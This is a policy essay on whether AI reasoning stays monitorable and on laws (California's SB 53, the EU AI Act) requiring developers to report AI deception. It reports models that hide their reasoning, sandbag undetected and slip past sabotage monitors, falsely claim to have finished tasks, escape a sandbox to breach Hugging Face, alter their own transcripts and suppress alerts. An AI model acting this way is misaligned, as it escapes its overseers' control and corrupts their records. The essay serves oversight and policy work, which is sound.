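A monitor that flags 90% of cheating and clears 95% of honest work scores 0.855. One that flags everything scores zero, and one that flips a coin scores 0.25. The score doesn't change with how often a model cheats, so researchers can use it to compare models that cheat at different rates. For the same reason, a company can't use the score alone to predict how many of its alarms will be right. The detector whose flags were wrong more than 99% of the time when deception was rare would still score 0.94. Guan and colleagues report anecdotally that false alarms from deception monitors haven't been a big bottleneck on OpenAI's internal coding traffic.

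The score is also lenient in tests that change the prompt. In a worked example from Guan and colleagues, a model picks a certain answer 25% of the time without a hint and 85% of the time with one. They can be sure of the hint's effect only for the 60-point difference, which is 71% of the cases where the model gave the hinted answer. A monitor that flags that share gets full marks for sensitivity. But in the example the hint decided 80 of those 85 points, so the monitor could miss a quarter of the influenced answers. Guan and colleagues chose this scoring method deliberately, because they usually can't tell which individual answers a hint changed. A regulator who wrote the score into a regulation would need to know that a monitor with full marks can still miss influenced answers.

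OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) summarises tests in which most of the leading models were fairly easy to monitor, though not perfectly so. Reading the chain of thought worked much better than reading only actions and answers, and models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. Asking a model about its behaviour afterwards also helped, especially when the monitor could read the model's reasoning about the follow-up question. Models were less forthcoming in their answers than in that reasoning, so a customer who sees only the answers is at a disadvantage.

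The exceptions include everyday kinds of deception. Monitoring did badly on a test of flattery, in which models judged whether someone in a real-life anecdote was in the wrong. It also missed some agents that couldn't complete a task because their tools had failed, but hid the problem or claimed to have succeeded. Guan and colleagues think this is because such a lie probably requires no reasoning. Chain-of-thought monitoring is likely to be most useful against planned deception, and much less useful against an agent that simply claims to have run tests it didn't run.

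The researchers also tested whether their evaluations would detect a model whose reasoning had been deliberately obscured. Scores fell sharply when they trained a model to make its reasoning generally uninformative. When they penalised a model for discussing three specific topics, only one of the 13 evaluations showed a drop, and it was small. A developer that reported only a few tests could easily miss the second kind of damage.

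The study used only OpenAI's own models as monitors, and they may have read OpenAI's chains of thought more easily than other companies'. The researchers also left out Google's and Anthropic's newest models because those companies gave customers only summaries of the reasoning. For the same reason, outsiders can't check most of what a leading developer says about its model's monitorability unless the developer gives them access to the full reasoning.

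### Are models becoming harder to monitor?

The trend looked reassuring in late 2025, when Guan and colleagues found that monitorability rose early in two of OpenAI's large training runs and then mostly held steady, apart from a considerable dip in the middle of one. In March 2026, OpenAI published CoT-Control, a study of whether models can deliberately control how they write their reasoning. Scores across 13 models ranged from 0.1% to 15.4%, so even the best model usually failed. A model that can't control its chain of thought will struggle to hide information from a monitor that reads it.

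GPT-6 Astra, released six months later, was harder to oversee. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra can control its chain of thought better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When OpenAI pushed the model to evade monitoring in tests, it could deliberately underperform without being detected and could sometimes get past internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of messages hidden in ordinary-looking text, and thinks the risk may largely be limited to tasks that need less reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute also found Astra more opaque than earlier models, according to the technology site The Stack.

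OpenAI stresses that Astra behaves better overall than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour. That figure is hard to interpret because Astra is also harder to monitor. If each model misbehaved 100 times, and the monitor caught Sol 80 times but Astra only 40 times, the number of flags would halve with no change in behaviour. The flag count is therefore weaker evidence than it looks, though OpenAI has other evidence, including tests of whether Astra stays within its authorised scope.

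Researchers disagree about the cause of the decline. Safety experts voiced alarm over accounts that Astra uses recurrent depth, which means running text through the same layers more than once (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that monitoring might get harder for reasons that don't depend on architecture. Tomek Korbak, the first author of the 2025 paper and now a researcher at OpenAI, attributed the decline to models becoming more intelligent, according to Gizmodo. In a guide to recurrent depth, Sebastian Raschka, who writes about how language models work, also questions whether the technique has much to do with hiding reasoning.

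If Pachocki and Korbak are right, a rule that preserved today's architecture wouldn't preserve monitorability. But both work for OpenAI, which chose the new design, and outsiders would need to know how deep Astra's loops go to test the claim. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research welcomed what OpenAI had disclosed about Astra's depth. In a comment quoted in *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, he added that a low figure could be the current setting of a "dial" that the company could easily turn up.

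OpenAI's own study of 10 November 2026 predicts that models will become harder to monitor. A result from December 2026 indicates that post-training (further training after a model has learned to predict text) can restore some monitorability, so a developer that found a problem late could try this before starting again. It would have to check the retrained model's reasoning carefully, because training can make reasoning look clearer without making it more informative.

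### Industry norms and verified reports

Current proposals range from industry norms to binding rules. In January 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founding members include OpenAI, published four norms in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The Forum asks developers to publish monitorability tests, avoid training chains of thought to "look nice", prefer architectures that need written reasoning, and weigh monitorability in design decisions. The second and third norms apply only "all else equal", and the Forum adds that other considerations may override several of its recommendations.

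That wording lets a company adopt a less readable design whenever it brings a large enough gain. Eight months later, a founding member had reportedly changed its architecture in a way that worried safety researchers, without necessarily breaking any of the norms.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is also voluntary. It lists transparency into chains of thought as one of several examples of emerging safety measures that developers could use. Developers that sign the code also agree to give independent evaluators access to chains of thought where these are available, which they would not be for a model that reasons entirely in its activations.

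Public reporting is patchy so far. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* proposes that developers report four things: how natural their models' reasoning is, how faithful it is, how well monitors detect misbehaviour, and how much it helps to read the reasoning. An audit of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind found that none of them covered all four.

Redwood Research asks companies to do more in *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026). They would regularly report their models' opaque serial depth and have outsiders verify it. They would share their evidence on monitorability with independent experts, who could run further experiments and publish their findings. They would also publish a policy explaining which designs worry them, what test results would reassure them, and how they trade monitorability against performance.

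The reports would cover internal prototypes as well as products, if they were at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Including prototypes is sensible because a company can abandon a bad design much more easily before building a product around it. Redwood also wants stress tests, in which researchers ask or train a model to misbehave covertly and measure how often the monitor catches it. Independent experts would review the evidence about every six months, and possibly whenever a new method produced a much deeper model.

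A published policy would have helped with Astra. OpenAI's system card states that the company "will not accept further degradation of monitoring beyond a limit", but Gizmodo notes that it doesn't explain how OpenAI might define the limit. A law could require developers to name the tests and the scores at which they would stop, even if it let them choose the scores. Outsiders could then at least check whether developers had kept to their limits.

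Companies will object that architecture is a trade secret, and the details of a new design can be very valuable to a competitor. Redwood proposes asking for very little detail. A company could report its model's depth as a multiple of a public model's, for example "about three times Gemma 3 27B". Verifiers could interview employees instead of inspecting the design, and employees would also have a confidential way to tell them if the reported figures were false.

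This would protect most of a design, but competitors could infer from a sudden jump from one to four times the reference depth that a company had probably adopted some form of recurrence. Redwood accepts that its proposal would disclose some intellectual property and thinks the public interest justifies it. Journalists reported Astra's recurrent depth around the time of its release, so an official figure may do a company fairly little additional harm. But interviews are a weaker check than inspection, particularly if only a few employees understand the whole design.

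### The monitorability tax

Keeping a model's reasoning readable can cost money, and the amount may determine which policies can work. People use "monitorability tax" for two different costs. OpenAI's researchers use it for the cost of making existing designs easier to monitor. They found that a developer could often replace a large model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks for longer. The smaller model was easier to monitor and nearly as capable, but used more computing power. They trained each model only once, so the size of the trade-off is uncertain.

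Delaney, Guest and Araujo, in *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, are more concerned with what developers would lose by giving up future designs that don't reason in language. In their report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, they treat this as a coordination problem. Everyone might be better off if all developers kept their models' reasoning readable, but each developer may fear losing to a competitor that doesn't.

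Delaney and colleagues recommend different policies depending on how the burden of keeping reasoning readable compares with the benefit to society. If the burden is small, companies could agree among themselves to keep reasoning readable. If it is larger, a government could require readable reasoning in sufficiently advanced models, or refuse to buy models that fall below some level of monitorability. If it is large enough that development might move abroad, governments would need an international agreement. Delaney and colleagues also outline ways to verify compliance, and want governments to start building the means to verify it now.

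Nobody knows how much efficiency developers will give up by keeping reasoning readable. *On keeping chains of thought monitorable*, written by one of the report's authors, describes an informal survey of technical AI safety specialists. Their median answer was that reasoning in activations would be ten times as efficient by the time AI matches human abilities in general, but the answers varied enormously. The paper's rough guess is that coordination might fail if the advantage is more than about threefold. If it were tenfold, a company that spends $1 billion a year running readable models could do the same work for $100 million with unreadable ones, so a voluntary promise to keep reasoning readable would probably not last long.

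A temporary rule might also backfire. If companies hold back for a few years and the agreement then collapses, they could apply a large stock of computing power to the new designs, and abilities could jump suddenly. The author is undecided whether this risk outweighs the benefit of a few more years of readable models. The risk is serious for an outright ban but smaller for reporting duties, which don't stop anyone from building the new designs.

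Governments could reduce the burden of keeping models readable as well as decide who bears it. Research that makes readable models cheaper would help under any of the three routes, and research into reading activations would be useful if developers abandon readable models anyway. For this reason, the institute recommends that outside researchers work on monitoring the next generation of architectures.

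### Should a law specify the architecture?

The simplest rule would require standard transformers or cap opaque serial depth, but it would also go out of date the fastest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, probably have lower depth than ordinary ones. Other unfamiliar designs may also be acceptable. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that DiffusionGemma, which refines its text over repeated steps instead of writing one token after another, keeps most of the benefits of a readable chain of thought. The paper warns that future models with other designs or training could be much more opaque.

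A rule against grading the chain of thought could also block useful safety work. Process supervision rewards a model for reasoning well, not only for correct answers. It might make models less honest in their reasoning, but it might also make them reason more safely. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, though far from clear, that the gain could be worth some loss of monitorability.

A cap on depth would also let through a shallow model that had become good at controlling what it writes. It seems better to use depth as a trigger for stricter testing. If a planned model is much deeper than a public reference model, its developer would have to run more demanding monitorability tests and show the results to outside experts before using it widely. All frontier models would undergo basic tests regardless of depth. The legislation would say only that monitors must be able to detect serious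 misbehaviour, and a standards body could revise the threshold and the tests. This wouldn't settle how well a monitor must perform, and Redwood itself says that researchers don't yet know which tasks to use or how hard to push the model.

### Reasoning as evidence

*Suspicious Minds* (O'Keefe and Winter, 2026) makes a legal case for readable reasoning. It argues that AI nobody can monitor undermines accountability, and that developers must not make AI more capable at the expense of people's ability to scrutinize it. The paper begins with a series of incidents from 2026, including one in which Anthropic's agents submitted a false tip to a real police department.

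The false tip illustrates what a chain of thought could add in court. An agent might send such a message because it had misread a document, invented facts to finish a task, or thought it was in a simulation. The police would receive the same message in each case. A court can't punish the agent, but the cause would affect whether the developer should have foreseen the message and whether its precautions were reasonable. If the agent had reasoned only in its activations, both sides would have to argue from the message and any surrounding logs.

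Using chains of thought as evidence gives developers a reason to clean them up. Korbak and colleagues worry that showing reasoning to users would create pressure to train it to look safe, partly to avoid legal and reputational risk. They don't recommend for or against publishing it. The Frontier Model Forum declines to recommend publication for a similar reason. The same pressure would exist if lawyers could routinely search chains of thought for embarrassing sentences. A duty to keep reasoning readable might then produce text that reads well but is useless for monitoring.

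The European Court of Justice's approach to trade secrets suggests a compromise. Developers would keep the records and show them to a regulator or court in confidence. They would also have to disclose whether they had trained the model on the content of its reasoning. A company can do this by accident, as OpenAI did when it graded chains of thought while training some of its models. OpenAI concluded that this was unlikely to have had a substantial effect. In *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, Redwood Research judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the added concern. Redwood could reach that view only because OpenAI had investigated the mistake and published its findings.

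### False assurance

Readable reasoning protects people only if the developer reads it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents working on a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's report on the incident, in which the company says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach, but OpenAI wasn't running that system on those agents. The company has an interest in showing that its monitor works, and nobody can rerun the incident to check. If the claim is roughly right, requiring developers to monitor capable agents during internal tests would have done more good in this case than any rule about model architecture.

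The records also need protection from tampering. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined the transcripts with Redwood and found that the agents had altered parts of about 7% of those it evaluated. All of the changes it found were small, but it couldn't rule out having missed more skillful ones. Auditors need a record that the system under investigation can't edit, so a useful rule would require developers to store reasoning in a protected location as the model produces it.

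Even a complete and unaltered chain of thought gives only limited reassurance. Korbak and colleagues warn that when a task doesn't require written reasoning, harmless-looking text is not strong evidence that the model is safe. In Astra's system card, OpenAI similarly describes the model's underlying alignment as the main protection, and monitoring chiefly as a source of visibility. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary on the release, praises OpenAI's candour but argues that the company seems to play down the loss of monitorability.

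If a model's chain of thought states a plan to deceive during a test, a regulator is justified in stopping the model and investigating. If a monitor finds no sign of deception in a million chains of thought, the regulator still has to ask how often the monitor catches the same kind of deception in stress tests. Where it misses half, as it might with an agent that falsely claims to have finished a simple job, checking the job itself would be cheaper and more reliable than monitoring the chain of thought.

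## Must developers report deception when they find it?

A developer that catches one of its models deceiving people can usually decide whether to tell anyone outside the company. Developers announced some of the 2026 incidents themselves, but in the best-known case the victim noticed first. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the break-in by OpenAI's agents days before OpenAI connected the attack with its own tests.

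Several other cases appear in a lawsuit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The introduction to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* describes attacks on databases of widely used code and on foreign government health databases. It doesn't name the targets, but the descriptions fit RubyGems, a public library of code for the Ruby programming language, and Australia's Medicare portal. Bonta also cites an announcement OpenAI made in early October. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), the company had discovered that agents working inside it could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts.

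The table adds two cases from news agencies. Anadolu Agency reported Anthropic's disclosure of test breaches dating back to April, and Reuters reported OpenAI's decision about GPT-6.1 Astra in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

| What happened | Who noticed | When outsiders learned of it | Deception or unauthorised action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, 11–13 July | Hugging Face | Hugging Face announced a breach on 16 July; OpenAI named its agents as the cause on 21 July | Unauthorised action, with some later evidence of deception |
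| Claude models broke into three organisations during tests, from April | Anthropic made the disclosure | 30 July | Unauthorised action |
| OpenAI agents attacked databases of code (probably including RubyGems) | OpenAI or outsiders; the complaint's introduction doesn't separate them | After the July attack | Unauthorised action |
| OpenAI agents attacked foreign health databases (probably including the Medicare portal) | As above | After the July attack | Unauthorised action |
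| GPT-6.1 Astra didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, so OpenAI shelved its October release | OpenAI, in internal tests | Press reports on 28 September | Unauthorised action |
| OpenAI's internal agents could suppress alerts and disable monitoring | OpenAI | Early October | Probably deception, if they did so |

Most of these cases involved a system doing something nobody had authorised, which is a different problem from deception. An agent can break into a database without misleading anyone. Suppressing alerts does deceive people, because an overseer who sees no alert will assume that nothing is wrong. In the Hugging Face case, the evidence of deception came only in August, when METR reported that the agents had altered some of their transcripts.

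The public cases are probably a minority. KQED pointed out in July that silence from companies such as Google DeepMind and Meta didn't mean they had no similar incidents. Meta disclosed one within days, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that Bonta alleges OpenAI told his investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. OpenAI replies that it has published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major lab has found.

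### California's deception clause

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since 1 January 2026, comes closer than any other American law to requiring developers to report AI deception. It lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require harm: a death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, a death or injury after the developer loses control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth concerns deception and requires no harm. News summaries often omit it, including KQED's and the one in CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

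A case must meet all five conditions of the fourth category:

1. The system is a frontier model, meaning a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning.
2. It "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer".
3. It uses them "to subvert the controls or monitoring" of that developer.
4. It does so outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".
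5. The way it does so "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

The last condition depends on the definition of a catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight; or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

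A developer must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. A large frontier developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the penalty provision doesn't cover them.

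The report can be very short. The state's form has to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident was associated with internal use of the model. The public can't obtain these reports through a records request. The office may pass them to the Legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, and each year from 1 January 2027 it must produce an anonymised summary. A developer could therefore comply without its customers ever learning that the model had deceived the developer.

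### Would the Hugging Face case qualify?

*When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, July 2026), a legal analysis, concludes that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the attack. According to The Next Web, Politico also reported that the incident fell outside the state's rules. Evidence that emerged in August strengthens the case for a duty on some conditions but doesn't settle it.

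The first condition is probably met. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the attack mainly to an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's most capable public models at the time. The statute defines a frontier model by its training, so it doesn't matter that OpenAI had never released this one.

Deception is harder to show. Arnold and Llerena note that the agents tried to complete their developer's test with stolen information, which might count as deception. But the agents may have just used every means available, and in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. OpenAI has since said that they communicated through unauthorised channels, and METR found the altered transcripts. However, the alterations were small, and using an unauthorised channel is secretive but doesn't necessarily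 give anyone a false belief.

The agents got around OpenAI's controls, since they reached the internet from an environment built to prevent it. But the third condition requires the model to use deception *to* subvert the controls. If the agents escaped by purely technical means and later altered a transcript for some other reason, the case would not meet the condition, even though it involved both deception and a failure of controls. Bonta alleges that OpenAI's models "attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". To use that allegation under SB 53, he would have to show that the models used the deception to subvert controls.

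The law excludes only an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior", which most naturally means deceiving the developer to get past its controls. KQED reads the exclusion more broadly, writing that it expressly covers the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking ability inside what it believed was a sealed environment. Arnold and Llerena think this test arguably falls outside the exclusion, and that seems the better reading, although OpenAI could reply that a hacking test is meant to elicit attacks on security controls in general.

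Arnold and Llerena think the fifth condition is the hardest to meet, because the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage. But the agents carried out a cyberattack without supervision and evaded their developer's control, both of which the statute lists as routes to catastrophe. It is unclear whether this made an incident with more than 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage materially more likely. The statute also gives no baseline for "increased", so a company could compare the risk with its own estimate from the week before, or with the risk from its previous model or a competitor's.

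Because the clause requires all the conditions to be met at once, it applies much less often than it would with any one of them alone. If each of the four disputed conditions had an independent 70% chance of being met, the clause would apply only 24% of the time.

Bonta's suit relies on California's unfair competition and public nuisance laws. The unfair competition law allows only $2,500 per violation for each defendant, but it doesn't require him to prove that a model deceived its developer.

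### Lies to users, testers and employees

A model that lies only to its users doesn't meet the second condition. If a chatbot told a million people that it had checked a contract when it hadn't, its developer would have nothing to report under the deception clause, even if the developer's own monitor caught every lie. The lies could fall under another category if they led to a catastrophe, since the statute's list of serious crimes includes "theft by false pretense". But the fraud would have to cause more than $1 billion in losses in a single incident, or contribute to deaths or serious injuries on the same scale. Much of the deception that researchers have measured, such as flattery and false claims to have finished a task, falls well below that level.

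A model that deceives a developer's own staff fits the conditions more closely. The agents that could suppress alerts were working inside OpenAI, apparently not as part of a test of whether they would. If they did suppress alerts and left the security team believing that all was well, the case probably meets the first four conditions. If OpenAI found only that they could, there may have been no incident. OpenAI may have reported the case to the state, but outsiders can't tell because reports are confidential.

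The clause could also cover sandbagging. Suppose a model hides its knowledge of biology on a test that its developer uses to measure that knowledge and decide whether release is safe. The test isn't designed to elicit sandbagging, the deception defeats a control, and a hidden ability to help with weapons would raise the risk of catastrophe. The clause may be most valuable in this case, but current detectors often miss this kind of sandbagging. By contrast, the clause exempts evaluations like the one in which OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade monitoring and found that it could underperform without detection.

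The exemption is sensible because without it, a developer that tested thoroughly for deception would file far more reports than one that didn't test at all. But the results of such tests are some of the best early warnings. Developers could report them in a separate, routine summary, which would preserve the information without treating every test that finds deception as an emergency. SB 53 already has a similar requirement. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

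### California's plans to widen the duty

On 18 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom ordered an expert review of California's AI safety laws. The experts were to consider adding loss-of-control incidents, such as the Hugging Face attack, to the definition of a critical safety incident, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026). Their plan, published two months later, recommends this change, according to Los Angeles Times' *Newsom arrives in D.C. with an AI plan* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reports that the experts also want to cut the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. These changes are only recommendations, and the Legislature was not due to return until 7 December.

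The wider definition would do more than the shorter deadline. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face and said so publicly on 21 July, which would have met even a 48-hour deadline. But the law may not have required OpenAI to report the incident at all. A duty to report loss of control would have covered it without a debate about what the agents intended.

However, it would not cover all deception. A model that sandbags on a test or lies to a user may stay under its developer's control in the ordinary sense. If legislators want those cases reported, they could keep the deception clause but drop its fifth condition. Developers would then have to report a confirmed attempt to deceive their monitoring, even if no one could show that it increased the risk of catastrophe.

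Arnold and Llerena would change the test more thoroughly, making reporting depend on how much the government or the public would learn about risk from an event. This would cover unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced abilities in fields such as biology, and failures of safety measures. Deception would be enough to trigger a report but not necessary. They also want regulators to be able to investigate and to ask for details that California does not request on its current form, including the agents' instructions, how the test models differed from public ones, how long the company took to notice, and whether it had seen earlier warnings.

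### Other states and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law, according to Arnold and Llerena, so all three laws share the gaps described above. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and allows 72 hours for a report. Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. In *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, Dunne (2026) describes the three laws as apparently coordinated, although only Illinois also requires independent audits. The shared definition lets companies apply one test to an event instead of three, but a mistake in the wording affects all three states until each legislature corrects it.

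The European Union bases its reporting requirement on harm instead. Under Article 55 of the AI Act, the companies behind the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A false medical assurance that put one user in hospital could qualify, although California's law would not cover it. A model that deceived its developer without causing harm would probably not qualify.

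Companies that have signed the EU's voluntary code of practice have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for most other serious harm. Each deadline is counted from when the company learns that its model was involved, and a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm is enough to require a report. The company then sends further reports as it learns more.

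On this schedule, OpenAI would have had until 25 July to report the Hugging Face attack, if it counted as a serious breach. OpenAI could still have argued that it was exempt because the main model involved was internal, and the AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. This is a significant gap, because developers use their most capable models internally first, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

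California and the EU would each benefit from adopting parts of the other's reporting rules. A combined law would require developers to report a model that deceived them, even if it caused no harm, and serious harm to a single user, even if no one could prove deception.

### The federal gap

No general federal law requires AI developers to report dangerous behaviour. A 16 September 2026 explainer from the broadcaster CNA describes other rules that might apply. A publicly traded company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. Every state requires companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal data. The Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that misrepresents the safety of its products. A company that finds a model deceiving its testers may have no duty to report it under any of these rules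 if no data leaks, no customer is harmed and investors have no reason to care.

A bill in Congress would require companies to report dangerous behaviour such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill", according to CNA. The bill would be much simpler to apply than SB 53's clause if it covered attempts and did not require a separate finding of catastrophic risk. It was still a proposal in mid-September. Senators were also considering a duty of care that would let the Commerce Secretary demand evidence that companies were taking precautions. When Newsom presented California's plan in Washington two months later, he still described it as a way to fill a gap left by the federal government.

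Meanwhile, the Trump administration has tried to stop states from filling that gap. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* attributes federal opposition to state regulation of frontier AI to concern about overregulation. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. In March 2026, the White House published a framework for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that would override state laws. Congress had by then twice declined to override them, as *Patchwork or Consensus?* (Hayden, 2026) recounts.

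An executive order can't repeal a state law by itself, so the reporting duties stand unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down. Under California's SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services can let developers comply with a federal rule instead if it is at least as strict, even if the reports go only to the federal government. This addresses much of the complaint about duplication. But if Congress overrode the state laws without creating its own reporting duty, the public would have less information than it has now.

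### Finding deception from outside

A government can get some evidence of deception without relying on developers. In 2026 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, looked for misbehaviour in transcripts that users had published. A user who notices that an agent falsely claimed to have run a test may well post the conversation online. Researchers can collect such posts, remove duplicates, and check whether the transcript supports the user's account. They don't need the developer's permission, and they can see how models behave in ordinary use, where a model has less reason to infer that it is being evaluated.

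Conversations that users post online can show that a kind of deception happens outside the laboratory, but not how often. Users post the conversations that surprise them, so the sample leaves out uneventful conversations and lies that nobody noticed. A rise in posts could reflect worse behaviour, more users or a story that went viral. Users can also invent a transcript, or crop a real one to hide an instruction to lie. Public posts also don't cover the internal models behind the most serious cases of 2026, because no member of the public was talking to them.

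Published transcripts are most useful as a check on developers' reports. If users keep posting examples of a model hiding failed tasks and its developer has reported none, a regulator can ask the company why. SB 53 also lets members of the public report critical safety incidents, though lying to users would usually fall outside the definition. The state may review the public's reports but is only required to review those from developers.

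### Vague triggers and too many reports

Companies have good reason to complain that SB 53 is vague. It doesn't define "deceptive techniques", "materially increased" or "discover", and the 15-day period starts when a company discovers a case. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* advises company lawyers to settle on their own definition of "discover". One company could start counting when a monitor flags a case, and another when an engineer reads the flag. A third could wait until its lawyers agree that the case meets all the conditions, which would let it investigate for months without missing a deadline.

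Arnold and Llerena point out that reports are meant to inform the government, but under the deception clause a company must report an incident only once it already knows a great deal about it. A better trigger would be an observable event, such as an agent disabling a monitor, altering a log or reaching a system outside its permitted environment. The company could report that event quickly and explain it later. Similarly, American consumer product law requires a manufacturer to report when it has information that reasonably supports the conclusion that a product has a dangerous defect, and the manufacturer can do so without admitting that the defect exists.

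A lower threshold would bring in more reports, and an agency that receives too many may overlook the important ones. It would certainly receive too many if companies had to report every alarm from a detector. The detector described earlier, with a 1% false positive rate, would generate about 10,000 reports for every million transcripts, nearly all of them false alarms. A duty to report only incidents that a person had confirmed would be much lighter. Suppose that five developers each reported 80 incidents a year, the number Bonta attributes to OpenAI. At two hours each, an initial reading would take 800 hours, about half a year's work for one person. If a tenth of the reports needed a further 100 hours of investigation each, the office would need roughly three full-time specialists in all. A state could afford that, though it might struggle to hire them.

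In *Trust but Verify*, a report on SB 53 for the Carnegie Endowment think tank, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) count the triage of incident information among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years. They also want the state to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. The state can do both if it separates collecting reports from investigating them. Officials could look first at incidents that are still going on or have affected an outside organisation, then at those in which a model defeated its developer's monitoring. They could store minor, familiar cases and analyse them in bulk, since a minor lie reported by four companies may matter more than a dramatic one that never happens again.

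The shorter deadline could make triage harder, because a company that has 48 hours to report will know little about the incident and its engineers may still be trying to stop it. Arnold and Llerena suggest a brief notice first and a full report once the event is over, with more relaxed schedules for many cases, possibly including ones like Hugging Face. Combining the two ideas would work better, with 48 hours for a notice of a few lines and then several weeks for an explanation.

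### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to silence companies and to make them speak. Trump's executive order of December 2025 asks officials to identify state AI laws that may violate the amendment by compelling developers to disclose or report information. Courts have traditionally been lenient towards rules that require a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts about what it sells, following *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), a Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertisements.

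Two more recent decisions favour the companies. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court blocked a requirement for online businesses to assess whether their services might harm children. Those assessments would have gone to the state in confidence, so confidentiality alone won't protect a reporting law. In both cases, the court objected to making companies give opinions on contested subjects.

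A statement that an agent disabled a monitor at 3 p.m. on Tuesday is much closer to a plain fact. But SB 53 also asks for the reasons an incident qualifies, so a company reporting under the deception clause has to state that its model used deceptive techniques and increased the risk of catastrophe. Researchers disagree about when a model is deceiving anyone, and a company might reasonably object to having to take a side. The state could avoid most of this problem by asking what the model did and drawing its own conclusions. This is another advantage of using observable events as triggers, and the government would lose very little information.

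### The incentive not to look

If companies must report deception only after they discover it, they can have a reason not to look for it. Each additional monitor may find incidents that the company then has to report, which takes staff time and can damage its reputation or lead to lawsuits. In July, OpenAI wasn't running its current monitoring system on the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and Bonta alleges that the company had ignored or missed signs of escapes in the preceding weeks. Under SB 53, the reporting period doesn't start when a company misses a sign, though missing it could breach other parts of the law if the company had promised closer monitoring in its published safety framework.

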